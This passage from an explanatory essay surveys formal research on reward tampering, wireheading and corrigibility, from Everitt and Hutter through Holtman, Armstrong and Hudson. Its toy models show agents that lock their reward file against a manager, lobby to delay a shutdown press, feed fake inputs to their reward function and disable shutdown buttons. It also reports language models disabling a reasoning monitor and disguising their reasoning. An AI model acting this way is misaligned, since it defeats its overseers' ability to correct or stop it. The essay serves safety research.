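Current-RF agent:    A₁ → S₂ → R₂ ← Θ₁
                     A₁ → Θ₂
```

A₁ is the robot's first action and R₂ is the reward that follows. In both cases the robot can earn reward by moving chairs and can also change the file. But the current-RF agent's reward depends on Θ₁, the file as it was before the robot acted, so there is no longer a path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

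If every path from an event to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent can benefit from the event only by learning something from it. For example, the robot may have a reason to turn on the lights before it sets out chairs, so that it can see where they go. Everitt and Hutter use the term "tampering incentive" only for cases where the agent could gain by controlling an event, rather than by learning from it.

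A missing path proves that the agent has no incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means only that influence is possible and the diagram contains no numbers. If the rewritten file gave a reward of 1 for an idle hour instead of 10, the standard agent would get 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 by tampering, less than the 3 it would get otherwise. It would then have no reason to tamper, yet the diagram would be the same. Everitt and Hutter accordingly claim only that standard agents "may" have an incentive to tamper, and they note an exception for a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

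The proof holds only if the researcher was right to leave certain arrows out of the diagram. Everitt and Hutter assume that the contents of the reward function do not directly affect the rest of the world. This could fail in the office if a second robot reads the settings file and helps only machines whose files mention teamwork. A current-RF agent could then get more chairs into the hall by adding a line about teamwork, so it would have a reason to tamper. Everitt and Hutter cite a similar case from game theory, in which programs read each other's code and an agent may have to change its own goal to make a good contract. They also assume that the score today's function gives to a future state does not depend on the future contents of the function. If today's file awards points for what the file contains tomorrow, the agent again has a reason to tamper.

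### When the goal is going to change

The score of 0 for tampering was based on the robot idling after it rewrote the file. It would idle because it would use the new file to choose its actions from the second hour onwards. But a planner might not take this into account, and whether it does makes a large difference to how safe the agent is.

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent collects rocks and diamonds until the function stops rewarding rocks, and then removes the rocks to make space for diamonds. Researchers call such behaviour time-inconsistent, or TI. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to handle it, which result in TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents (called TI-aware and TI-unaware in an earlier version).

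A TI-considering agent predicts how a change in the file would change its later behaviour. It first works out what it would do in the last hour for every possible content of the file. It uses those answers to work out what it would do in the hour before, and continues back to the present. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow the present file to the end.

Suppose the manager is going to change the goal after the first hour from adding rows to removing them, because the event has been cancelled. If the change goes through, the robot will remove a row every hour from then on, and each of those hours counts as −1 under the old file. A TI-considering robot that accepts the change scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If it spends the first hour locking the file so that the manager can't edit it, it scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it locks the file. A TI-ignoring robot assumes that it will keep adding rows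 whatever the manager does. It scores accepting the change at 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and locking the file at 2, so it leaves the file alone.

| Plan | Score for a TI-considering agent | Score for a TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work for three hours, with no change of goal | 3 | 3 |
| Rewrite the file first | 0 | 2 |
| Work and let the manager change the goal | −1 | 3 |
| Lock the file first, then work | 2 | 2 |

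The TI-considering agent's scores are the accurate ones, and it resists the manager because it correctly predicts how the change will affect its present goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally try to preserve their goals for this reason, and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) were among those who confirmed it formally. In the diagram, the incentive appears as the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the file affects the next action, which affects the chairs. The exception for the agent's own decisions does not apply because A₂ may serve a different goal, so Everitt and Hutter treat A₂ as another agent's decision.

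Current-RF optimisation fully removes the incentive to tamper only in TI-ignoring agents. A TI-considering agent gains nothing by making its rewards more generous, but it does gain by controlling its reward function, and it will use that control to keep people from correcting the function. The same incentive can be useful against accidents or attackers, since it leads the agent to guard the function from them.

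A TI-ignoring agent tolerates correction but does nothing to help. In the grid, it will walk across the reward tiles if that is the shortest route, even though this reverses its goal. If the channel the user sends corrections through breaks, the agent has no reason to repair it. Everitt and Hutter also imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may correctly predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will then try to change the agent's goal. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards diamonds, and by the time the user changes the goal, neither of them can stop production. An agent can therefore tolerate correction without leaving the user able to correct it, a distinction that also matters in models of shutdown.

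Designers who do not write an explicit planner may get one of these agents without choosing it. Everitt and Hutter cite work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on SARSA and Q-learning, two standard methods for learning how valuable each action is. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so the estimate reflects any change of goal that makes the agent act differently. Q-learning calculates the estimate as if the agent will next take the action that currently looks best. SARSA may therefore be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. This usefully links the theorem to systems that people train, but only in how agents treat changes in their goals. Neither method gives the agent query access to its reward function.

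### False inputs to a sound reward function

An agent can leave its reward function unchanged and still give it false input. Everitt and Hutter change the grid so that the reward function's input covers only the agent's own square and the eight around it. Stepping on certain tiles adds fake diamonds to this view, and they stay there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by memorising the way to the goal area, covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going there. Current-RF optimisation does not prevent this, because the current reward function also rewards fake diamonds.

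An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the images accurate, because it needs them to navigate. If the cameras are separate, the agent can falsify every image the reward function receives without affecting its own navigation. Ring and Orseau described an extreme case in 2011, the "delusion box", which an agent builds around itself to control all its inputs.

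The remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent uses its observations to work out the state of the hall, predicts how each plan would change that state, and applies the reward function to the predicted state. In symbols, R(Sₖ) replaces R(Oₖ), where O stands for an observation. The robot knows that a photograph of chairs would leave the hall empty, so the plan to use one scores 0. In the diagram, the only remaining paths from the camera to the reward pass through the robot's later decisions, so the robot's only reason to influence the camera is to get better information.

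Although this seems to invite the agent to tamper with its beliefs instead, Everitt and Hutter's agent scores a plan by what it now believes would happen, not by what it would believe afterwards. If it predicts that erasing its memory would leave the hall empty, it gives that plan a low score, even if its later self would think the hall was full. Everitt and Hutter compare the worry about tampered beliefs to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which lets a person believe that life is perfect.

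Everitt and Hutter concede that something like this happens in practice, since agents that plan with a learned model of the world often find plans that score well only because the model is wrong. They reply that their claim is about the planner and the model together. If the planner alone counts as the agent, the model is part of its environment, and the planner may well have an incentive to exploit it. They expect this failure to be fairly harmless because it usually makes an agent ineffective. The reply is consistent, but it means that the theorem's conclusion depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

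Belief-based rewards also make the labelling problem harder. An agent that taped up a picture of a diamond will have beliefs about both the picture and the diamonds in the goal area, but the reward must depend only on its beliefs about the diamonds. Everitt and Hutter say that the agent's representation, or even the environment, may have no clear boundary between the two. The representation may also be unreadable to people and may change as the agent learns. They suggest training the reward function on people's judgements as the agent's representation changes, which makes the result depend on honest feedback.

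### The easy and hard wireheading problems

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the easy problem of wireheading as a standard agent's incentive to hack whatever system gives it reward. His "observation-utility agent" avoids this by assessing future plans with its current evaluation system, whereas a standard agent predicts what that system will output later. This is the same idea as current-RF optimisation. Everitt equated the hard problem with feedback tampering but thought that input tampering fitted neither category, so the paper's three-way division adds something to Demski's distinction between easy and hard problems.

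Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why the hard problem is difficult to avoid. An agent needs some values before it can learn better ones, because without any it would have no motivation to learn. If it learns while it works, its current values guide that work, which affects the evidence it gets about which values to adopt. Many agents would use this influence to prevent further changes to their values.

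In 2011, Daniel Dewey described an agent that learns its values. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent starts with probabilities for many possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and revises them as it acts and observes. To choose an action, it scores every possible future using the probabilities it would hold in that future, whereas a current-RF agent uses the probabilities it holds now. The difference matters if the agent can arrange its own evidence. If a robot of Dewey's kind could get the manager to say "chairs don't matter", it would score a future with an empty hall as satisfactory, because in that future it would believe the statement.

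Everitt and Hutter give a numerical example. A user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. Each attempt to collect a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25, so two attempts earn 0.5 on average. The agent can instead consult a fool who always says "rocks", and then collect a rock, which always succeeds. A standard agent consults the fool because it scores the rock by the latest feedback, which gives 1. A TI-ignoring agent scores the rock by the feedback it already has, which gives 0, so it tries to collect diamonds.

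A TI-considering agent does worse when it can avoid feedback. If the expert and the fool both chase it through the grid, it runs from both, because either might change its present goal. Once one has caught it, it runs only from the other. The TI-ignoring agent runs from neither, but it doesn't look for the expert either. It ends up with the right goal only if it is more likely to meet the expert than the fool, and Everitt and Hutter say that designers have to ensure this.

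One of two more ambitious remedies is uninfluenceable reward modelling, in which the reward depends on what the user really wants. The agent never sees this and can only infer it, using feedback as evidence. An agent that reasons correctly with probabilities cannot expect in advance to move its beliefs in a direction of its choosing, so it gains nothing from asking the fool and has a reason to keep the expert available. But this works only if the designers have correctly specified how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and what the agent did to obtain it. The agent can't learn these likelihoods from its data, because it never observes what the user wants. If the designers treat the expert and the fool as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

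In counterfactual reward modelling, the agent predicts what feedback the user would have given if a different, safe policy had been in charge, then scores the real outcomes with a reward function trained on that feedback. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where the agent can meet only the expert, so the fool's feedback has no effect. Someone still has to supply the safe policy, and the agent has to predict accurately what would have happened under it. Both remedies solve the problem in theory by moving the difficulty into a specification, which has to define, directly or indirectly, what counts as corrupted feedback.

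### How far Everitt's reply holds

Everitt's reply to the commenter holds for actions, which need no labels. The TI-ignoring agent walks across its own reward tiles, and nothing in its calculation marks them as special. Without such marks, however, the agent has no protection against stepping on them. Everitt and Hutter suggest a reward function that penalises stepping on the tiles, but whoever writes that penalty has to know which tiles they are.

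Everitt's claim that the method needs only query access requires a qualification from the paper itself. Everitt and Hutter write that in a world with a modifiable reward function, query access corresponds to telling the agent how the state divides into S and Θ. So the division, which Everitt calls a conceptual tool, is also an input to the algorithm. This input is easy to provide when Θ is a file, because the robot can copy the file before planning and run the copy on each predicted future.

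The same division appears in observations when the agent learns its goal. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong translates Everitt and Hutter's model into one he had developed with others. He finds that Everitt and Hutter split the agent's observations into data, from which it learns about the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. He notes that how people designed the diagram doesn't affect the agent, which applies a fixed procedure to the data. This supports Everitt's view of diagrams as tools for the researcher, but the procedure still has to receive the right observations as data. If the manager says the hall looks fine, for example, she might be judging the robot's work, or she might only mean that she is leaving for the day.

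An earlier design, from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), came closer to avoiding such divisions. It gave the agent two sets of beliefs. One set, B, predicts which reward r the agent will observe in a state s. The other, C, assigns probabilities to the utility functions u that the user might have, which imply how likely each reward would be if the signal were accurate. The agent may take an action only if B and C give each reward the same probability in every state that could follow.

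Suppose a chess agent can receive −1, 0 or 1 and doesn't yet know which positions count as wins, so C gives each reward a probability of 1/3. If the agent rewires its sensor to report 1 every time, B gives that reward a probability of 1. B and C then disagree, so the rule excludes rewiring even though nobody has listed it as forbidden. The proof starts with the agent's belief in u after observing r, which is C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). Multiplying this by B(r | s) and summing over all rewards gives the belief the agent should expect beforehand. When B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel and the sum is C(u), the belief the agent started with. The agent therefore can't expect any permitted action to shift its belief about what the user wants, and its score depends only on the states it brings about.

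This answers the commenter's complaint about labelled actions more directly than the 2019 method does. But the designers have to supply two sets of beliefs, B and C, that agree whenever the sensors are working. If they disagree about an ordinary chess position, the rule will forbid an honest move. The method therefore replaces the problem of labelling actions with the problem of constructing these beliefs robustly, which the 2016 paper leaves open.

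Query access would be easy to provide when the reward function is a program on a nearby computer, which is the case Everitt and Hutter mostly have in mind. They reject using the same method against input tampering, where the agent would score the future with the camera as it works today, because the relation between the world and an image is usually too complex to give to the agent and is outside the designer's control. The same objection applies to a reward that comes from a person.

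Unlike a file, which returns a score at once and is unchanged afterwards, a manager takes time to answer and may change her mind while doing so. The robot may also have chosen the wording of the question. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot assuring its user that people who have their agents collect rocks will enjoy luxurious comforts in the afterlife. Such a query is itself an action that changes the answer, whereas the proof relied on Θₜ being settled before the agent acts. A manager would also face too many queries to score them all, since a robot that chooses among three actions in each of ten hours has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of actions to compare.

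Designers therefore collect a limited number of the manager's judgements, train a neural network to imitate them, and let the robot query the network. Current-RF optimisation then works as before on the network in its present form, and a TI-ignoring robot has no incentive to alter the network or the manager's later comments. But the theorem doesn't show that the network represents what the manager wants. If the robot's earlier behaviour influenced the judgements, the network is already corrupt, and the robot will still optimise for it. Other methods try to weaken this influence when the feedback is collected. In decoupled approval, for example, people judge a different action from the one the agent takes.

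A physical process can be harder still to query. Suppose the robot's reward is the reading on a set of scales under a stack of chairs. Nobody can query the scales for tomorrow's reading. The robot could predict it, but an accurate predictor that has seen the robot lean on the scales will forecast a high reading whenever the robot leans on them again. The robot would then be maximising predicted reward, as a standard agent does. The designers could instead write a rule that rewards the robot for the number of chairs in the stack, and let the robot query that rule, treating the scales only as evidence. This removes the incentive to lean on the scales, provided the robot can tell from its predictions how much of the weight would come from chairs.

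## Formal models in which accepting correction is a separate choice

A current-RF robot locks its settings file against its manager if it foresees how an edit would change its later behaviour. Other researchers have tried to make agents accept correction even when they foresee all its consequences. Their proofs depend more heavily on the separation assumption because they treat correction as separate from the rest of the agent's world, either as a marked event or as a choice the agent makes alongside its ordinary actions.

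Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong defined this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed its shutdown button, would not prevent a press, would not cause one, would build only sub-agents and successors that also obeyed the button, and would otherwise pursue its normal goal. None of the designs they considered met all five requirements.

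### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simulated car factory. In each of 25 time steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to signal that petrol production should stop, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. People normally press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

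The agent obeys the button but also lobbies to delay the press. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a step of production earns 20 before the press and 10 after it, so each step of delay is worth 10. A step spent lobbying forgoes one petrol car, worth 2. If that step delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the agent gains about 6 and gives up 2. In simulations where each act of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button before the factory closed.

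Holtman could stop the lobbying by changing how much an electric car earned after the button press. When each car earned exactly 2, the agent earned 20 per step whether or not the button had been pressed, and it did not lobby. At 1.5 it still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Designers would have to get this figure exactly right before starting the agent, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the figure instead.

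Armstrong's solution, called utility indifference, is to make the agent calculate the figure itself when someone presses the button. Let U_N be the agent's score under its normal goal and U_S its score under the goal that applies after a press. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If someone does, it gets

U_S + E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where E means the expected value. In the factory, 19 steps remain after the sixth. The agent expects 19 × 20 = 380 from carrying on with petrol cars and 19 × 10 = 190 from switching to electric ones, so the compensating term pays it 190. It now expects 380 whether or not anyone presses the button, and lobbying would only cost it petrol cars. Nothing it does after the press can raise the compensation, so it builds electric cars to earn the rest.

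The formula has a serious flaw, which Soares and his co-authors described as an incentive to manage the news. Suppose the office robot is waiting for a delivery of chairs that will arrive with probability 0.5. Its normal work is worth 10 if the chairs arrive and 0 if they don't, so its expected score is 5. But it could arrange for someone to press the button exactly when the delivery fails. "No press" would then imply that the chairs had arrived, and E[U_N | no press] would rise to 10. The robot would score 10 if the chairs arrived, and the compensating term would raise its expected score to 10 if they didn't. It would double its expected score without making the chairs more likely to arrive, and it would cause presses, which the requirements forbid.

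Designers can avoid this by calculating the term for an imagined intervention on the button that gives the agent no information about the delivery. But the agent is still only indifferent to the button being pressed, so it has no reason to repair a broken button, and it will build a successor that ignores the button if doing so takes slightly fewer resources.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) show what designers must supply for such methods. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of visitors look their age. The robot earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses 1 if a human check finds that it gave or refused a band wrongly, but only 1% of visitors are checked. Giving a band to someone who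 looks too young is worth about 0.99 to the robot and refusing is worth 0, so it gives one to everybody.

One remedy makes the reward for a drink depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Someone who looks too young is an adult with probability 1/3, so selling them a drink is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the robot no longer gains by handing out extra bands. For this to work, the designers need a function that gives the probability that the event occurred, based on the complete record of what the robot saw and did. They could easily write one for "this visitor has a wristband", but writing one for "the manager has freely decided to change the goal" would be much harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the agent knows the true model of its world.

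### The argument over Holtman's proofs

Holtman built on Armstrong's idea and claimed to meet all five requirements with a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents. The layer also gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, which indifference alone does not. In the model, one function determines how the agent, the machines it builds, the people around it and the weather all change, so there is no categorical distinction between them. The proof covers "non-hostile" universes, and Holtman warns in the abstract that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

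In an online discussion of corrigibility, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not yet looked at Holtman's paper but would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had read about six pages, also thought the abstract claimed too much. He believed Holtman was probably assuming a known environment and an agent whose concepts the designers understood, so that they could find "someone pressed the button" in its model of the world. Turner said that nobody knew how to do this robustly and that the paper should flag the assumption. He also objected to calling an agent corrigible for satisfying a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. But he agreed that toy models could be useful and that progress on off-switches was possible without solving the problem of locating concepts in an agent's model.

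Holtman replied that the critics were judging the paper by a utopian standard. The paper defined six properties, proved that an agent had them under stated conditions, and explored those conditions in much of its 35 pages. One of the conditions was in the abstract. Holtman added that existing AI systems routinely recognise a simple stop signal. Turner answered that even if the signal was a single 0 or 1, an agent would still have to distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman had deliberately avoided this problem by making any press stop the agent, whatever caused it. No learned classifier seemed reliable enough to tell people from rocks in every emergency, and Holtman considered an occasional accidental stop acceptable.

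Holtman did state a condition, and it was hasty to judge a long mathematical paper mostly by its abstract. But "non-hostile" refers to forces that could break the safety layer, whereas Turner was asking how the designers would find the button in the agent's model of the world. The one-signal design makes that easier because the designers have to identify only one thing, but a learned model of the world may not represent the button in any form they recognise. Holtman's later work supports Turner on the use of the word "corrigible", since the revised paper mentions a case in which an agent provably meets every listed requirement and is still less corrigible than people would like.

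### Leaving interruptions out of the state

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong took a different approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They let an operator occasionally override the agent's actions and asked whether the agent would still learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Suppose the office robot earns 1 for carrying in a chair from the yard and 0.6 for straightening chairs indoors. It rains half the time, and then the manager brings the robot back in before it can pick up a chair. A trip to the yard therefore earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from what actually happens will learn to avoid interruptions by staying indoors, although nobody intended to discourage it from fetching chairs.

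Q-learning can avoid this bias because it values the walk to the yard as if the robot will go on to pick up a chair. Orseau and Armstrong had to modify SARSA because it learns from the interruptions. Their guarantee covers only agents whose state contains neither the interruption signal nor the agent's own policy. If the state included a working stop button that switched the robot off, Q-learning would treat the button like any other obstacle and learn to disable it.

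### A refusal that costs nothing

Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, tries to remove this restriction in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026). Hudson's method, first published in October 2025, allows the agent to know about the button, its own goal and what it will do if that goal changes. Hudson argues that Orseau and Armstrong's method cannot handle an agent that knows these things, and that a later method of Holtman's has a similar problem. According to the paper's summary in the 2026 listings of ICML, a large machine learning conference, there was previously no reliable way to specify a goal that allows updates without hurting performance.

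The method changes the agent's goal in several steps. First it makes the agent short-sighted, so that it maximizes only the reward for its present action. That reward is the total the agent would expect from the action under its original goal. This step alone doesn't make the agent corrigible, because an action that protects the original goal has a high expected total. Hudson therefore also lets the agent refuse correction without effort. Each action now pairs a base action, such as a move, with a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives during it. An agent with the original goal would reject updates instead of spending effort on blocking them.

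Finally, Hudson pays the agent as much for accepting as for rejecting, plus a bonus δ (delta):

R(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ

Q(s, a, reject) is the total discounted reward the agent expects under its original goal if it takes base action a in state s, rejects any update and keeps pursuing that goal.

In Hudson's main example, a robot crosses a grid to a target and has to pass a tile that may send a shutdown request. A button elsewhere in the grid disables these requests. Suppose the target is worth 32, each move after the first reduces this by 5%, and the tile sends a request with probability 0.9. If the direct route takes six moves, the target is worth 32 × 0.95⁵ = 24.8 at the start. If the route past the button takes ten, it is worth 32 × 0.95⁹ = 20.2. A robot that goes straight there and accepts shutdown reaches the target only a tenth of the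 time, so it expects 2.5. With δ = 8, the four options are worth:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, reject shutdown | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Press the button first, reject shutdown | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 20.2 | 28.2 |

The original robot goes straight to the target and rejects shutdown. If the designers merely forbid it to reject, it takes the detour, because that yields 20.2 rather than 2.5. The transformed robot goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. It gets the same bonus for every base action, so the bonus gives it no reason to take the detour. It also gets the bonus whether or not a shutdown request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

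### What the theorem requires

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates from designated channels were certain to have no effect on its goal. The transformed goal meets this definition because its rewards contain only the values of rejecting updates, and a rejected update has no effect. In the main theorem, Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well on the original goal as the original agent until the first update request. Hudson also shows that the transformed agent will let people override an action partway through.

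The theorem covers only goals that don't place value on the agent's having a particular goal. An agent that wanted to remain a chair-arranging agent for its own sake would still resist change after the transformation. Hudson's performance guarantee also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, apart from some chance that an update fails to take effect. Everitt and Hutter needed much the same assumption, which fails in an office where a second robot reads the settings file. Hudson expects real violations mostly to favour the transformed agent, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with a machine they can correct.

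The separation assumption appears three times in this model. The state has one part for the agent's goal and another for everything else, a function marks which updates came through designated channels, and each action has a separate component for accepting or rejecting correction. Hudson deliberately builds the kind of labelled group that the commenter objected to in 2019.

This is more defensible than it sounds, because the designers don't have to label every other way of resisting correction. The robot could press the button, hide from the manager or cut the network cable, but each of these has some downside for the robot, and none achieves more than refusing, which has no downside. Hudson therefore expects the agent to give up all such methods, including ones its designers never thought of. Engineers can then build the separation themselves instead of hoping that it already exists.

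But if refusals sometimes fail, Q(s, a, reject) includes the risk of shutdown, and pressing the button may become worthwhile again. In the example, the detour to the button reduces the value of the target by about 18.5%. A request arrives with probability 0.9, so the robot prefers the detour if refusals fail more than about 21% of the time. If the detour takes only one extra move, a failure rate of about 6% is enough, and if the button lies directly on the route, any failure rate above zero is enough. The transformed robot inherits these preferences, so it would press the button even though it chooses to accept shutdown.

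Hudson mentions a related problem, in which an agent can block updates without losing anything. Even with a perfect refusal, the theorem gives the agent no strict reason to leave such a channel alone, so designers have to ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting any channel. This may be hard in an office where one misplaced chair can block the camera that detects the manager's signal.

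Hudson's method again relies fully on labelled actions when it is extended to agents that build other agents. The extended method lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, which removes one reason to build incorrigible ones. It also penalises every action that creates an agent without the same property. The proof assumes that the set of such actions is known. Hudson leaves a proper definition of this set outside the paper's scope, but suggests approximating it in the short term as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The commenter's objection applies directly to this part of the theory.

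The transformation also gives some protection against reward tampering. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewriting its goal would come too late to change the reward for that choice. Current-RF optimisation relies on a similar idea. Hudson proves that the protection holds even for an agent that has learned to value the reward itself.

But the transformation copies the original goal with all its faults. If a photograph of chairs would satisfy the office robot's original goal, the transformed robot will still put one in front of the lens. It will accept a correction afterwards if someone notices the photograph. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do great damage before anyone can request an update. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt have proposed that an agent should also keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, and that shutting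 it down should do no harm. Hudson leaves both requirements to the original goal.

### The gridworld experiments

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks trained by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts rewards. In one experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down with probability 0.9. One tile represented the designated shutdown channel, and the other represented an undesignated channel that an attacker might use. Each tile had a button that disabled it, and the agent could also refuse shutdown by the designated tile. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

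Hudson compared the transformation with an ordinary agent, agents that earned an extra 2 or 128 for accepting shutdown, and an agent that could not refuse. Each version had 64 training runs. When both tiles started out active, the results were:

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
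| Extra 2 for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Extra 128 for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

The tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so the transformed agent accepted shutdown about as often as it could. When the tile started out disabled, the transformed agent always reached the target, so it lost no performance in that setting. The most direct support for Hudson's theory is that the agent that could not refuse requests usually went out of its way to disable the tile.

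The comparison with the large reward is weaker because the agent trained with it had not learned to maximise its reward. It could have earned 128 by accepting shutdown and only 32 by reaching the target, yet it nearly always refused shutdown. Every agent first practised rejecting shutdown for 512 episodes, then trained for another 1,024. The large reward might have done much better with longer training or a different start, although in theory it would then have taught the agent to seek shutdown.

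In the other experiment, an agent earned 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it had a 90% chance of receiving a signal that would replace its policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agent to ignore supervision when picking fruit and to accept the replacement. With fruit on 40% of the tiles, the transformed agent accepted a replacement in 98.2% of runs and the ordinary agent in about 5%. An agent that could not refuse replacement picked 0.5 supervised fruits per run, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary agent, and fewer ripe fruits.

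With plentiful fruit in this experiment, an agent given a large reward for accepting updates accepted them in 96.4% of runs, compared with 97.7% for the transformed agent. When only 20% of the tiles had fruit, its acceptance rate fell to 74.4%, compared with 95.0% for the transformed agent. The agent with the large reward also tended to ignore a ripe fruit beside it and look for a supervised one, as the theory predicts for an agent that gets more reward when it is corrected.

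These results show that a network can learn the transformed goal in a small world. They don't test the separation assumption, because Hudson built the designated tile, the buttons and the option to refuse without penalty into the grid.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by prompting them. The models had to cheat to pass a set of coding tests, while a monitor read their reasoning and blocked their code if it detected cheating. When Hudson told them to pass the tests without getting caught and showed them how to disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. This fell to 1% when Hudson told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without doing so. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning also nearly disappeared, falling from 17% to 0.1%, although Hudson's instruction covered this less explicitly. The fall from 73% to 1% mostly shows that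 models follow an explicit instruction. Hudson did not train the models on the transformed reward, so the test provides little evidence about whether training would instil the goal.

### Practical objections and replies

When Hudson presented the method online, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, questioned whether it suited current training. The method works naturally for an agent that estimates the value of each action. But developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, partly because these methods work better with a huge number of possible actions. Garriga-Alonso didn't see how to apply the transformation to a policy made of probabilities.

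Hudson answered that the network could have an extra part to estimate action values. Training would sample several actions, average their values, weighted by probability, and make the better-than-average actions more likely. For a language model, it might be enough to estimate the value of the situation before and after the text that makes up an action. The paper gives an algorithm for the first approach, and the gridworld agents show that it can work on a small scale. The separate value estimate brings a new risk, because a network trained to predict accurately may influence the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete to remove that incentive.

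Garriga-Alonso also objected that designers cannot rely on the agent to accept correction until it has learned what happens when it rejects correction. Learning this seemed safe only in a simulation. Hudson agreed that training outside a simulation was difficult but saw this as a problem for any method of training very capable AI. A pretrained model that already understood the world well could shorten the dangerous period.

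The objection deserves a better answer than this, because Hudson's method especially needs real refusals. An agent that has never refused an update has no experience from which to predict the results of refusing. Hudson therefore suggests that an agent's choice to accept should sometimes fail to take effect during training. The method does reduce the risky experience it needs, because accepting and rejecting lead to the same results whenever no update arrives, so the agent can learn the value of both choices from those steps. But the agent still has to learn about refusal in the situations where people most want to correct it.

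Garriga-Alonso still doubted whether trained systems pursue their rewards at all. Hudson agreed that present models probably don't optimise for anything in the strict sense, but expected future ones to become more goal-directed. In the meantime, training on the transformed reward would reinforce accepting updates and never reinforce giving up reward to avoid them. This defence relies on which behaviour training reinforces rather than on the theorem about ideal agents.

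### Separating the values instead

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), separates the agent's values instead of its actions. His agent has five utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing its task. They are weighted so that the safety functions take priority over the task. If the task reward can be at most 10, the penalty for an act of disobedience has to be more than 10. Nayebi's agent will give up any amount of task reward to obey, whereas Hudson's ranks its base actions exactly as the original goal does.

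Nayebi also proves a limit on how likely the agent is to violate its safety requirements when it has learned each function with a small average error and plans slightly less than perfectly. Hudson's theorem assumes exact action values, so Nayebi's is closer to what engineers could build. But a function with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few rare situations, and a capable planner may seek out those situations because they appear to offer the most reward.

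Both approaches still need a great deal of labelling. Hudson's designers have to mark the update channels and supply one reliable choice between accepting and rejecting correction. Nayebi's have to train functions that detect lies, an obstructed switch and harmful side effects. The commenter thought an agent would need common sense to make judgements like these. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it, so his guarantees depend on nobody, including the agent itself, having changed the functions.

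## Formal models that place the agent inside its world

An agent may be able to alter much more of itself than its utility functions. A real robot's planner and memory sit on hardware that the robot can overwrite, unplug or damage. A fully naturalised model would have to include all of these in the world. In 2019 the commenter objected specifically to labelled actions, but the phrase "not fully naturalized" implies a standard, and it matters whether any model meets it.

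### AIXI and the anvil

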